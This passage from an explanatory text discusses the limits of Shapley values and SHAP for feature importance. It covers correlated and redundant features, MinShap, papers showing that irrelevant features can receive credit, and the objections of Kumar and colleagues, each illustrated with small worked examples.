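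This test is conservative when features are proxies. A feature that passes is safe to drop, but one that fails may still be redundant. For example, if $f=3x_1-2x_2$ and the two features are exact copies, both have large Shapley values on the shuffled data, even though a model using either one alone could match $f$ on all real data.

Methods that measure what a feature adds once all the others are known have the opposite problem. If a model uses two copies of a feature equally, as in $f=\frac12x_1+\frac12x_2$, neither adds anything once the other is known, and we could wrongly conclude that both are dispensable. In simulations with pairs of near-copies, *Null importance* found that the loss from leaving out one useful feature was too small to distinguish that feature from noise.

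The same paper tests MinShap, which replaces the Shapley average with a feature's smallest contribution to any coalition. On a dataset of 461 tumours with 300 highly correlated molecular features, every feature's MinShap value was zero. Ordinary Shapley values are less prone to this because they average over coalitions, many of which don't contain a near-copy of the feature.

Two papers argue that Shapley values can give zero to relevant features even when computed exactly. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) also finds cases where irrelevant features get more credit than relevant ones. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that this reversal can happen for yes/no functions with any number of variables. In these papers, a feature is relevant if it appears in an irreducible rule, which is roughly a set of feature values that guarantees the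 prediction but would no longer do so if any value were removed.

Suppose a model outputs 1 if either of two independent, fair binary features is 1, and we explain its output at $(1,0)$. Since $x_1=1$ guarantees the output, $x_2$ is irrelevant once we know $x_1$. Its Shapley value is still −0.125, because learning $x_2=0$ before $x_1$ lowers the expected output from 0.75 to 0.5. That seems reasonable if we want to know which facts raised or lowered the expected output, but it would mislead someone who wanted to know which facts were enough to guarantee the output.

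### Wider objections and some replies

Kumar and colleagues conclude that Shapley values are unsuitable as a general measure of feature importance. They call the choice between the marginal and conditional rules a "catch-22", because the marginal rule relies on unrealistic inputs and the conditional rule requires us to model the data and choose which features count as players. Causal knowledge can help, but the results then depend on how much of it we have, which they consider a significant limitation.

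Some unrealistic inputs are easy to avoid. In one example, the third feature is the product of the first two, so replacing it separately can produce inputs where that equation is false. We can treat the multiplication as part of the model and explain $g(x_1,x_2)=f(x_1,x_2,x_1x_2)$. This works whenever software calculates one feature from others. It doesn't help with features such as occupation and working hours, where neither determines the other.

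The objection to additivity applies even when features are independent. If a model multiplies $d$ independent features with mean 0, each gets $1/d$ of the output, whatever its value. With inputs of 10 and 0.1, both get 0.5. A defender can reply that every feature is necessary, since the expected output stays at zero until we know them all, so an equal split is fair. But then we can't learn from the shares how much the output would change if we altered one input.

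Kumar and colleagues also warn against using the shares as advice. Let $f(x)=2-(x-1)^2$, where $x$ is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The average output is 0, so a person with $x=1$ gets a share of 2. They might try to increase $x$ further, but this would lower the output, which is already at its maximum. One reply is that a Shapley value explains why an output differs from the average, and someone who wants a different decision should ask which changes would produce it.

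Kumar and colleagues cite a study in which many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP showed but still used it to decide whether a model was ready for deployment. Another study they cite found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether predictions were correct. Changing the value function wouldn't fix these problems and could make them worse, since conditional and causal values are harder to explain than marginal ones.
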